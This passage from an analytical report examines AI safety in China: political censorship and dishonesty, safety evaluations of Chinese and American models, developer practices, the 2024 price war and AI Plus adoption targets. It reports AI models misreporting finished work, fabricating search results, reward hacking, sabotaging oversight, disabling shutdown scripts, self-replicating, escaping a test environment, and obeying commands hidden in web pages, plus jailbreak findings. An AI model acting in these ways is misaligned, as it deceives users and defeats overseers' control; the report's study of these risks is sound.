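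Models can also acquire a slant without a regulator. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, presumably because of the Chinese text they learned from. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, compares CrowdStrike's finding with the deference that xAI's model Grok shows to its owner. Still, Pan and Xu's refusal rates show a large difference in degree between Chinese and non-Chinese models on Chinese politics.

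Commercial training has produced a more worrying kind of dishonesty. Casademunt and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which claimed to have finished tasks it had not done, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, which made up a report of search results. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained in a way that let it cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious. This behaviour counts as misalignment, unlike censorship, because no developer wants it. Chinese developers who train coding agents by similar methods presumably face the same problem, with or without content rules.

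### An experiment that could settle it

A fairly cheap experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could give four copies of one open-weight model the same ordinary training, then add about 6,000 political examples to each. The examples would teach one copy to refuse openly, another to evade, another to make false statements and another to answer frankly. The researchers would then test each copy on Betley and colleagues' questions, on secure coding, and on tasks where an agent can hide a failure. They could repeat the experiment with the political examples mixed into a realistic amount of other data to see whether dilution removes the effect.

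If only the copy trained on falsehoods became less honest elsewhere, the limit on refusals in China's registration standard would be a safety problem. The CAC could then reduce that problem by letting models openly decline political questions. The party would lose some propaganda but would not have to allow any criticism.

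## Safety evaluations of Chinese models and developers

Until someone runs that experiment, the available measurements cover finished models and whole companies, so they show how safe a Chinese model or developer is but not how safe it would be without party-state oversight. A model that helps to plan a cyberattack may do so because the CAC mostly tests political answers, or because its developer has few safety staff or was hurrying to match a rival. The measurements also cover misuse much better than misalignment, because a tester can check a model's refusals simply by making dangerous requests.

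### Concordia AI's risk index

In 2025 Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control in models from 15 leading developers worldwide.

Concordia gives each model two scores. The capability score reflects how much harm the model could help cause, based on tests such as answering questions about cyberattacks and correcting faulty laboratory protocols. The safety score reflects whether the model refuses dangerous requests, whether it still refuses when a user tries a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), and whether it is honest. Concordia combines the two scores into a Risk Index, which is highest for capable models with weak safeguards.

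The index helps identify the most worrying models, but it is a poor measure of a developer's safety effort. It rises if a developer makes its model more capable and leaves its safeguards unchanged. Concordia found that reasoning models scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety.

Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found record risks in all four areas. Over the previous year the highest risk index had risen by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biology, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemistry. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. Those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in biology, cyberattacks and chemistry, but Concordia reported no such fall for loss of control. Tencent's Hunyuan had a steep rise in biology risk, but the sharpest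 increase in loss-of-control risk was in an American model, xAI's Grok.

Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, since a model that lies may also misreport its abilities or actions. Only four models scored above 80 points on its honesty test, and 30 percent scored below 50. Honesty in conversation is an imperfect proxy for this risk, because a model can answer questions truthfully and still disable a shutdown script when working as an agent.

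In May 2026, Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. One would expect this split given the tools developers have. They can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse more requests, which Chinese firms already do for political questions, but they have no equally simple way to train out deception. Concordia's platform also covers American developers, so the split is not peculiar to firms under party-state oversight.

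Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise may come from new tests or a new way of scoring, so the new indices may not be comparable with the 2025 percentages. As a Beijing consultancy, Concordia needs good relations with Chinese companies and officials. That would give it a reason to flatter Chinese models, but its first report ranked two American model families as the safest.

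### Refusals, hijacked agents and other tests of misuse

A test by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found the widest gap between a Chinese and an American model. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the test's tasks, which covered offensive hacking and biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in ability on these tasks, so its help with them would be useful.

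Z.ai must train a chatbot to refuse forbidden political questions before registering it in China, and the same method would teach a model to refuse requests for help with hacking. A refusal rate of zero therefore suggests that Z.ai did not prioritize refusing such requests. Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse, which would explain the low priority.

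Publishing the weights may also be part of the reason, since a developer gains less from training a model to refuse requests if users can remove the refusals. Henry Papadatos, the head of SaferAI, says the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested how AI agents respond when an attacker hides a command in a web page or email they read. Agents running on DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions, according to the main findings of *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. The ratio does not show how often this happens, since it could mean 12 percent against 1 or 60 percent against 5. An agent that obeys a hidden command is pursuing the attacker's goal, so the result is weak evidence of how it would behave when nobody is attacking it.

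CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 and the joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 measure how far those models trail American ones, which is a separate matter from how safe they are. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which by Remler's count had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all of them weeks or months after the models came out. He wants one within 72 hours of each release. That would be enough time to run a ready-made test of refusals but hardly enough to look for concealed behaviour.

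Both sources have a stake in the answer. CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, and Remler, a former State Department official, set out to describe threats to American security. His complaint about Western researchers is still worth taking seriously. He says they study American systems almost exclusively and give Chinese developers "a free pass". If he is right, Chinese models have faults that nobody outside China has looked for.

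American safeguards are also far from secure. Far.ai, another nonprofit, tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 and found hundreds of jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request, according to The Next Web. The British government's AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, but according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. The effort a developer puts into safeguards evidently makes a large difference within months.

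Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. The researchers were from outside the company, and the models were already in use. By the end of October 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that Kimi was giving less help with cyberattacks.

### Tests for misaligned behaviour

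Reward hacking is the easiest kind of misalignment for testers to measure. A model does this when it scores well on a task without doing what the task was for. In a 2016 OpenAI experiment, an agent learning a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same three targets because this earned more points than finishing the race. Colville recounts in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that OpenAI named reward hacking as a main cause of the Hugging Face break-in.

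The security company Gray Swan has compared American and Chinese models on 25 scenarios that offer a chance to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 percent, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Open-weight models from China's Z.ai and Moonshot and the American chipmaker Nvidia were among the worst. But two closed American models also cheated often, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic stand apart from the other developers more clearly than American developers do from Chinese ones. Gray Swan sells AI security and developed some of its new benchmarks with Nvidia, although it says it pays for its public evaluations itself. Nvidia's poor results make favouritism towards it unlikely.

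Chinese researchers also test for misalignment, and the most thorough published work comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a risk framework that sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for concrete threats that could lead to them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) applied the framework to 13 models, eight of them Chinese but none from DeepSeek. It tested them for hacking, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. One self-replication test keeps an agent under threat of termination to see whether it copies itself to another machine.

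Three of their findings bear on misalignment.

- When 1 to 5 percent of a model's training data was contaminated with bad examples, the model became dishonest in unrelated areas. Reducing the share of bad examples brought only marginal improvements in honesty.
- Agents that stored memories and built their own tools picked up unsafe shortcuts as they went along. Reminding them of safety rules gave only superficial protection.
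- Agents that interacted with other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not clearly become less safe.

The contamination result weakens the assumption that ordinary training data dilutes political falsehoods until they are harmless. However, the bad examples were misaligned data or biased user feedback, which may affect a model differently from official answers about Taiwan. The result on safety reminders matters for the standard China is drafting for agents, because the easiest way for a company to claim compliance is to give an agent a written instruction to stay within limits.

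The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, co-wrote the report. According to Concordia AI, he has also chaired TC260's new working group on AI safety since March 2026, with a CAICT official among his deputies. This gives the laboratory an interest in seeing its own tests become national standards. If Beijing wanted a mandatory test for deception, the working group's chair would also already know how to design one.

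*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that another state-linked group, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has tested more than twenty models and found widespread weaknesses. Chinese experts therefore know about these problems in their own country's models and are free to publish them.

A commercial test of DeepSeek's version 4.1 found the same split as Concordia. Fangcun AI, a Chinese company that sells safety services, reported large improvements over earlier DeepSeek models, which brought version 4.1 close to leading closed models in several areas. But the model sometimes prioritized finishing a task over the restrictions on how it could work, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Fangcun's chief executive said the problem was common to the industry. The American results suggest that this is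 true, though the chief executive may also have said it out of tact, since Global Times is a state newspaper.

In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a British government test environment, which shows that a model several months behind the frontier can do so. A single incident is not enough to tell whether Chinese models escape more often than American ones.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

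Tests of models don't measure how a company is run. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, grades companies on this twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. All three Chinese companies failed. They appear here with the other two that failed and the one that came first.

| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | xAI (US) | Mistral (France) | Anthropic (US) |
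|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, such as tests for dangerous abilities | F | F | F | D- | F | C+ |
| Current harms, such as benchmark results, watermarks and privacy | C- | C- | D- | F | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | D | F | B- |
| Existential safety, such as plans for keeping control of advanced AI | F | F | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance, such as protection for whistleblowers | F | D- | F | F | F | B |
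| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall | D- | D- | F | F | F | C+ |

One company each from the United States, China and Europe failed. The three Chinese firms average 0.74 on the index's numerical scale, where a D is worth 1. This is close to the 0.77 average of the three Western firms outside the top three (Meta, xAI and Mistral).

The Chinese firms did best on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta. Chinese law also covers this area most fully, with rules on content, privacy and the labelling of AI output. All three Chinese firms failed on risk assessment and existential safety, where the law requires very little. The institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to "the Chinese regulatory environment" and says that neither has shown safety leadership of its own. Its reviewers also criticised Chinese firms for leaving existential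 safety to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity".

Reviewers suggest, based on their reading of documents, that oversight lifts firms to the legal minimum and gives them an excuse to stop there, but no one has measured this effect. DeepSeek scored about half as much as Alibaba, although both work under the same laws.

The grades measure openness as well as safety, because the reviewers relied on public documents and a survey. Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that tested its models carefully and told nobody would get a poor grade. DeepSeek's grade could therefore be unfair, although outsiders have no basis for trusting undisclosed tests.

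Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, which helps explain why even Anthropic got only a D+ for existential safety. National bias is less of a concern because one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads the Beijing safety institute and helped write its benchmark. The index leaves out ByteDance, Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent and Baidu, so it covers less than half of China's main developers.

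### What the developers do themselves

Seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI anquan in December 2024, and thirteen companies signed commitments on the safety of agents in February 2026. The agent commitments are voluntary, but a government-backed industry alliance led the effort, so the state had a part in them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries, including the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish policies on how they would test for severe risks and respond to them. By 2025 twelve companies had published such a policy, none of them Chinese, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Future of Life Institute found in mid-2026 that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had not published one.

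The American frameworks have since weakened. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, and that some made a pause conditional on what competitors do. A written framework is therefore modest evidence of restraint, but it lets outsiders notice when a company breaks or rewrites it, as they did here.

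When American developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes its safety tests and their results. Colville finds that many Chinese developers withhold the details of their internal tests, so outsiders have to look for clues in technical papers about how the models were trained. The papers describe agents that took advantage of network access their test environments allowed, and some that crashed their developer's own infrastructure. None describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming an outside organisation. Such incidents may not have happened, or they may have gone unpublished.

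The same papers discuss reward hacking fairly openly. In June, Alibaba's Qwen team wrote that it was "not a bug that can be patched" and follows inevitably from training a model hard towards an imperfect goal. The Future of Life Institute also credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek has been working on ways to reduce reward hacking in its agents. According to Mint, the company advises people who build agents to restrict their permissions, isolate complex tasks and require human approval for important operations. These precautions would limit the damage from a misaligned agent, but customers have to apply them themselves.

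According to the risk newsletter Sentinel, Z.ai has, as a precaution, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, which it says approaches frontier models in hacking ability.

ByteDance has made the largest organisational change. In October 2026 Seed, its AI research unit, set up a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness under Yan Lin, who reports directly to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. The department will write rules for how models should behave, train models to follow them, build safety tests and monitor risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* reports that Seed is the first leading Chinese laboratory with a separate department for this work. Most others have handled alignment within their general security and compliance systems.

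That last detail gives some support to the worry that political compliance crowds out alignment. When one office handles both, the work with a legal deadline is likely to come first. Separating them should help, and Seed promises the department computing power comparable to that of the teams building its main models, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. But the hiring drive is for only ten researchers, and ByteDance has not said publicly that the department can stop a release.

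Seed gives a commercial reason, which is that customers will not use agents on a large scale unless the agents stay within their limits. If that is right, the market is pushing ByteDance towards safety in this case. Officials may have encouraged it too, since the announcement came six weeks after the CAC warned about models that escape their test environments.

### CAICT's benchmark, and what happens to a model that fails

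CAICT is the closest to the government of the bodies that regularly test Chinese models. Its AI Safety Benchmark, launched in 2024, initially covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. Version 2.0, from February 2026, adds agents, the use of AI in industries such as energy and finance, and a "frontier safety" category that includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. With this category, CAICT now nominally tests for misalignment.

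CAICT's testing lags behind its new benchmark. The results it published in 2025 covered only false statements by models and the security of coding models. Its first results of 2026 covered agents on phones and other devices. Concordia AI reports that these agents seldom produced harmful content but often failed to refuse malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the benchmark, and Concordia could not tell when CAICT would test for the frontier risks and publish the results.

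CAICT's tests have found serious problems. In July 2025 it tested 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. It published detailed results for the two high-risk models without naming them, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A hospital or bank choosing a model therefore couldn't tell from the results which two to avoid.

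The tests are voluntary, and companies that take part can receive a certificate. Neither ChinAI nor Concordia mentions a penalty for a bad result or a requirement to fix faults before launch. CAICT probably keeps the results anonymous because it depends on companies to volunteer and belongs to a ministry that wants them to prosper. Officials may press a company in private, which would have some effect because regulators can summon its managers. But customers and competitors can't add pressure if they don't know which companies failed.

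Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who defends China's approach to regulation, said in an interview that ChinAI summarises that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government."

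## The 2024 price war and what the state did about it

Relying on researchers to behave ethically is riskiest when competition is fierce, because firms losing customers have the most reason to cut corners. In May 2024, China's main AI developers cut their prices one after another for just over two weeks. If the party-state restrains races between its firms, it had a good opportunity to do so then.

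### May 2024, day by day

Developers charge for their models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. A million tokens is roughly 700,000 English words. On 6 May DeepSeek released its V2 model at 1 yuan (14 US cents) per million tokens of input, the text a customer sends, and 2 yuan per million tokens of output, the text the model writes. Baidu was charging 120 yuan for its Wenxin 4.0 model at the time, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*.

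Zhipu, now called Z.ai, followed on 11 May, but only with an entry-level model. In an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he considered ByteDance the first real follower because it matched his price with its flagship. ByteDance began selling its Doubao models to businesses on 15 May and advertised the main one as 99.3 percent cheaper than the industry average (Lv 2024, *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector*). That average was 120 yuan, although DeepSeek was already charging 1 yuan.

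On 21 May Alibaba cut the prices of nine models. Baidu made two of its own models free about four hours later. Tencent and iFlytek, a company known for speech recognition, joined in the next day.

| Date | Model | Before (yuan per million tokens) | After (yuan per million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek-V2 | New model | 1 for input, 2 for output |
| 11 May | Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | 5 | 1 |
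| 15 May | ByteDance Doubao, main business model | New to the market | 0.8 for input |
| 21 May | Alibaba Qwen-Long | 20 for input | 0.5 for input |
| 21 May | Baidu ERNIE Speed | 4 for input, 8 for output | Free |
| 21 May | Baidu ERNIE Lite | 3 for input, 6 for output | Free |
| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-lite | 8 | Free |
| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-standard | 10 for input, 10 for output | 4.5 for input, 5 for output |
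| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-pro | 100 for input | 30 for input, output unchanged |

Baidu's old prices come from Pandaily's *Baidu Announces Two Main Large Models Will Be Available for Free* and most of Tencent's from Futu News.

Not every developer joined the price war. Lee Kai-Fu, head of the start-up 01.AI, kept his newest model at 20 yuan and said that price wars end in losses for all sides. *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* (Zheng, 2024) reports that Moonshot tried asking its users for tips.

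To see what the cuts meant for a customer, suppose a company wants 50,000 complaints summarized. If each complaint is 2,000 tokens long and each summary is 400, the job takes 100 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens.

| Model | Cost before (yuan) | Cost after (yuan) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Hunyuan-standard-256k, for long documents | 14,400 | 2,700 | 81% |
| Tencent Hunyuan-standard | 1,200 | 550 | 54% |
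| Baidu ERNIE Speed | 560 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | New model | 140 | |

Tencent advertised an 87.5 percent price cut on its long-document model, but that applied only to input. Output prices fell by half, so customers whose tasks generated more text than they took in saved less than the advertised figure.

### Lower costs, subsidies and losses

A developer can charge less because its costs have fallen, because its other businesses cover the difference, or because it accepts a loss to win customers. The last two are signs of racing, but lower costs are not in themselves, since the firm can then cut prices without giving anything up.

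DeepSeek has the best claim to lower costs. It redesigned the part of the model that tracks how words relate to each other, and the new design needed only 5 to 13 percent of the usual memory. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his price left a small profit. KrASIA reported a gross margin above 70 percent, but only if the servers ran at peak load all day, which no service manages.

Costs were falling at other firms too. Baidu said that running its models cost 1 percent of what it once had. Falling costs explain how firms could afford some of the cuts, but not why they all made them in the same fortnight. Baidu made models free within four hours of Alibaba's announcement, too soon for a drop in its own costs to be the reason. Zhang Junlin, a research head at the social network Weibo, told Yicai that an internet company has to follow when a competitor cuts prices or risk falling behind. He thought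 the models had become so similar that little besides price set them apart.

The big companies also had other income. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent rent out computing power, and a cheap model attracts customers for it. Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Cloud triggers a fierce battle* (2024) described the cuts as a land grab. Baidu gave away two models but still charged for adapting them for customers and running the adapted versions. Tencent made an adjusted profit of 50.3 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2024, so it could afford to give away a small model indefinitely. Fu Sheng, the head of the app developer Cheetah Mobile, pointed out that start-ups had no such business to support them.

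It is harder to tell who sold below cost. Liang said his large rivals had much higher costs than DeepSeek and were matching its prices at a loss, following what he called the "subsidy-burning logic of the internet era". But he was judging their costs from outside, and the comparison made his own engineers look good. In *ByteDance launches Doubao-1.5 Pro, maintains positive gross margins despite low pricing*, Jiemian News cited unnamed sources who said that Doubao still had a positive gross margin after the cuts and that the margin on the 1.5 Pro model was 50 percent. Both accounts could be right if ByteDance's costs fell after Liang spoke in July 2024. Gross margin leaves out the cost of training a model, so a firm with a 50 percent gross margin can still lose money overall.

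Z.ai is the clearest case of selling below cost, with a negative gross margin on its cloud service in the first half of 2025. This suggests that the firm competing hardest on price was a start-up with little revenue rather than one of the large tech companies.

### What regulators did at the time

Regulators appear to have done nothing about the price cuts. Reports from May 2024 mention no summons, investigation or fine, and no official citing a rule against the cuts. China's price law already banned selling below cost to drive out competitors, but to enforce it, officials would have had to work out what each firm spent to produce a token. That figure is hard to calculate for a company like Alibaba, which runs its models on the same servers as its other cloud services.

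The closest thing to an official reaction came from two analysts at CCID, a think tank under the industry ministry. In *人工智能大模型“价格战”的原因及影响分析*, 王 and 王 (2024) worried that the price war would drive out start-ups and so weaken Chinese innovation. They also expected cheap models to bring a boom in new applications and more business for cloud providers. They noted that OpenAI had cut its prices four times, so falling prices were not unique to China.

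Their advice was mild. They wanted the government to guide companies from competing on price to competing on technology, develop performance tests so that buyers could compare models, and support start-ups. They did not suggest a minimum price, and the only kind of anquan they mentioned was the security of customers' data. Two analysts do not speak for the ministry, but their advice fits the government's priorities at the time. Singer and Sheehan place the price war in one of Beijing's lenient periods. The economy was also weak, and youth unemployment had reached 21.3 percent the summer before. The government therefore had little reason to object when Chinese companies offered businesses AI almost for free.

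### Two more years of cuts

Prices kept falling. In June 2024 Zhipu cut the price of its most popular model by more than half, although its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said this was not "a simple price war", according to TechNode (2024). In July Baidu cut the prices of older models by up to 83 percent and launched Ernie 4.0 Turbo at 60 yuan per million output tokens, according to Bloomberg (2024). In December Alibaba made its third round of cuts that year, lowering the prices of models that interpret images by more than 80 percent. Baidu had been charging 59.90 yuan a month for the best version of its chatbot. In February 2025 it made the chatbot free and cited lower running costs, according to Fortune (2025).

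By the Lunar New Year of 2026, Chinese AI companies were paying people to use their AI. Alibaba's campaign was worth 3 billion yuan, Tencent's 1 billion and Baidu's 500 million, or about $645 million in all, according to TRT World's *AI driving New Year consumer demand in China* (2026). Alibaba gave out bubble tea vouchers that people could redeem by asking its Qwen model to place the order. More than 10 million orders came in within nine hours, overwhelming shops and crashing servers. The aim was to get people into the habit of using AI while hundreds of millions of them were on holiday. ByteDance's Doubao had about 163 million monthly users and Qwen had passed 100 million, according to the Asia Society.

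The cuts continued into the second half of the year. Analysts told Jiang (*AI for less*, 2026) that prices would fall further because models were becoming more alike and cheaper to run. In July SiliconFlow, an independent company that sells access to AI models, filed for a stock market listing in Hong Kong. China AI Dispatch's *The Toll Booth* reported that the company's revenue had grown by 653 percent in a year and that it was losing money on its sales. Semafor's *China’s AI giants target enterprise profits* reported that Alibaba and DeepSeek both launched cheap new models in August, and that Chinese technology shares fell.

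Z.ai, by contrast, raised prices and withdrew discounts in 2026, after the gross margin on its cloud service had recovered to 22.4 percent in the second half of 2025. No regulator is known to have asked it to do this, so it seems to have done so because customers were willing to pay more.

### The campaign against involution

Beijing's attitude to price wars in general had changed by then. Companies in several industries were ruining each other with discounts, so regulators began a campaign against *neijuan*, or involution, meaning competition so intense that it destroys profits without benefiting the competitors.

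On 13 February 2026, during the Lunar New Year promotions, the State Administration for Market Regulation summoned seven internet companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance's video app Douyin. Officials told them to avoid cutthroat competition and obey the laws on unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and online commerce, according to Cheng (2026), in *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition*. The same day, the regulator issued antitrust guidelines that name selling below cost as one of eight high-risk practices, as Caixin's *China Takes Aim at Online Platforms’ Monopolistic Practices* (2026) reported.

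This is probably the closest that Chinese regulators have come to restraining competition in AI. Three of the seven companies had just announced large AI promotions, and *China regulatory update* (2026), by the law firm CMS, lists promotions involving new technologies among the subjects of that year's enforcement. But the reported warnings were about platforms and promotions in general. Several of the companies were also competing in food delivery and online shopping, which may have worried officials more. The summons did not end the AI giveaways. Five days later, Caixin's *China’s Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026) described Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as spending billions of yuan on them over the holiday.

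The new rules are also a poor fit for AI models. A revised law on unfair competition took effect in October 2025, but its main new rule on pricing stops platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost, which doesn't cover a developer that underprices its own model. Antitrust rules against selling below cost normally apply to a company that dominates its market, and it would be hard to show that any Chinese developer does when dozens of them sell similar models.

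Later enforcement did not target AI prices. On 11 June Beijing's city regulator summoned five shopping platforms and accused some of them of failing to prove that they had spent the 10 billion yuan they advertised in discounts, according to Global Times' *Major e-commerce platforms in China summoned by market regulator* (2026). Jiang's report of a deepening AI price war appeared five days later. In September Shu Wei, a vice minister at the national regulator, promised to investigate the costs of firms that engage in "malicious low-price competition" and to keep up the effort until 2030, according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026). A case against an AI developer would need this kind of cost investigation, but Shu spoke about competition in general.

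Such a case might not achieve much, judging by the car industry. On 14 January 2026 three government bodies summoned the main makers of electric cars, demanded an end to excessive competition and threatened "severe penalties". By the middle of the month, nearly all of the ten largest carmakers in China were running new promotions, according to The Business Times' *Beijing warns carmakers as price war escalates* (2026). BYD kept its prices and added features, and Tesla offered longer interest-free loans. AI developers could similarly keep their price per token and give tokens away. Zhipu was already offering new customers 25 million free tokens in 2024.

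Beijing stopped Ant's stock market listing with a single decision. To end a price war, it has to change what dozens of firms gain from undercutting each other, and then keep monitoring them. A safety standard for all AI developers would also require changing incentives and monitoring many firms, but a developer might gain fewer customers by breaking it than by breaking a price rule. Price cuts attract customers, who may not reward a developer for skipping a safety test they never hear about.

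### Whether a low price makes a model less safe

Officials who let prices fall may still be strict about safety. A low price reduces a developer's profit and increases the use of its models, but it does not directly change how carefully the developer trained them. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues does not include prices. The price war is therefore evidence about misalignment only if losing money or competing for users makes developers less careful.

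Losing money could raise the risk of misaligned AI by leaving developers less to spend on safety. 王 and 王 warned that a long price war would squeeze hiring, computing equipment and data centres. A developer might drop its safety researchers first, because customers would not notice. But it would also have less to spend on training powerful models, which would lower the risk. And if safety testing costs around 1 percent of training a model, as Astral Codex Ten estimates, a developer that can afford to train a model can also afford to test it. The published margins and profits do not separate safety from other costs, so they cannot show whether any developer cut its safety spending.

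The little evidence about outcomes does not support a simple link between price pressure and weaker safety. DeepSeek said that it sold at a profit, and it had no outside investors until 2026, so it should have been under less pressure than its rivals. Yet the Future of Life Institute graded it below both Z.ai, which had sold at a loss, and Alibaba, which had a cloud business to promote. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but Concordia AI's risk scores also don't fit a simple link. The scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax fell in three of its four risk areas during 2025, while prices were still falling.

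Competition for users is a more plausible link. Tan Dai, who runs ByteDance's cloud business, said at Doubao's launch that training a good model requires heavy use. Doubao was already handling 120 billion tokens a day. 王 and 王 also considered user data a reason for the price cuts, since real conversations help a developer improve its model. Low prices therefore speed up capability gains somewhat, and a developer that needs users quickly has a reason to launch early. Alibaba's bubble tea campaign is a small example of that haste. Its servers failed because too many people used them. This was an ordinary engineering failure, not misalignment, but the company had connected a model to real shops and payments before it knew whether the system could handle the demand.

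Low prices also make any fault in a model matter more, because companies run more copies of it. Suppose a company runs a thousand agents and each writes a million tokens a day. At the 120 yuan per million tokens that Baidu charged in early May 2024, the output would cost 120,000 yuan a day. At DeepSeek's price it would cost 2,000 yuan, or about $280. A company that pays $280 a day for a thousand agents will not hire many people to watch them. On the other hand, cheap tokens let outside researchers test a model far more thoroughly than they could otherwise afford. The party-state wants AI widely used and has set targets for this, so it would be unlikely to raise prices just to slow deployment.

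Ending the price war could even make the race for capability worse. Officials and their advisers mostly want companies to compete on something other than price. 王 and 王 recommended competing on technology, Shu promised to steer firms towards quality and efficiency, and the authorities have urged carmakers to compete through technology. This is sensible for cars, but AI developers with healthier profits would put more of them into building stronger models sooner, which is the kind of competition that is dangerous in the race model. Higher prices would make Chinese AI safer only if regulators also required developers to spend some of the extra money on testing for misalignment.

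## National catch-up goals and the AI Plus deployment targets

Chinese officials had little reason to stop AI from becoming cheap, because their superiors want people to use it almost everywhere by 2030. A developer might shorten a safety test to beat a competitor, but it might also do so because a mayor needs a better adoption figure by December, in which case the pressure comes from the party-state rather than the market.

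### From catching up to adoption

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the country to become a global leader in AI by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. According to Singer and Sheehan, provinces and cities responded by writing their own AI strategies, building research parks and offering subsidies to attract companies. Officials also redirected government venture capital funds towards AI, including in inland areas that private investors had ignored.

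AI Plus, which the State Council launched in August 2025, continues the same strategy, according to the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute. But it gives officials different targets. In *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), the State Council set a target of more than 70 percent "penetration" for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The goal for 2035 is for China to have become a "smart society", with no numerical target.

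In October 2025, the party's Central Committee wrote AI Plus into its recommendations for the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan. It called for carrying out the initiative in full and taking the lead in industrial uses of AI. It also called for better AI laws and ethical rules.

The percentages are imprecise because the State Council does not say whether they refer to people, households or companies, and it counts smart devices, such as phones and cars, together with agents. A family that buys an AI phone and a hospital that lets an agent order its drugs might both count as adopters, although a misaligned agent could do far more damage in the hospital.

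### How Chongqing turned the target into assignments

Chongqing, a municipality of about 32 million people in south-west China, shows how a national goal reaches local officials. In its AI Plus action plan of December 2025, the city government set itself a deadline one year earlier than the national one for the first target.

| Year | National target for adoption | Chongqing's target |
|---|---|---|
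| 2026 | None | Over 70% |
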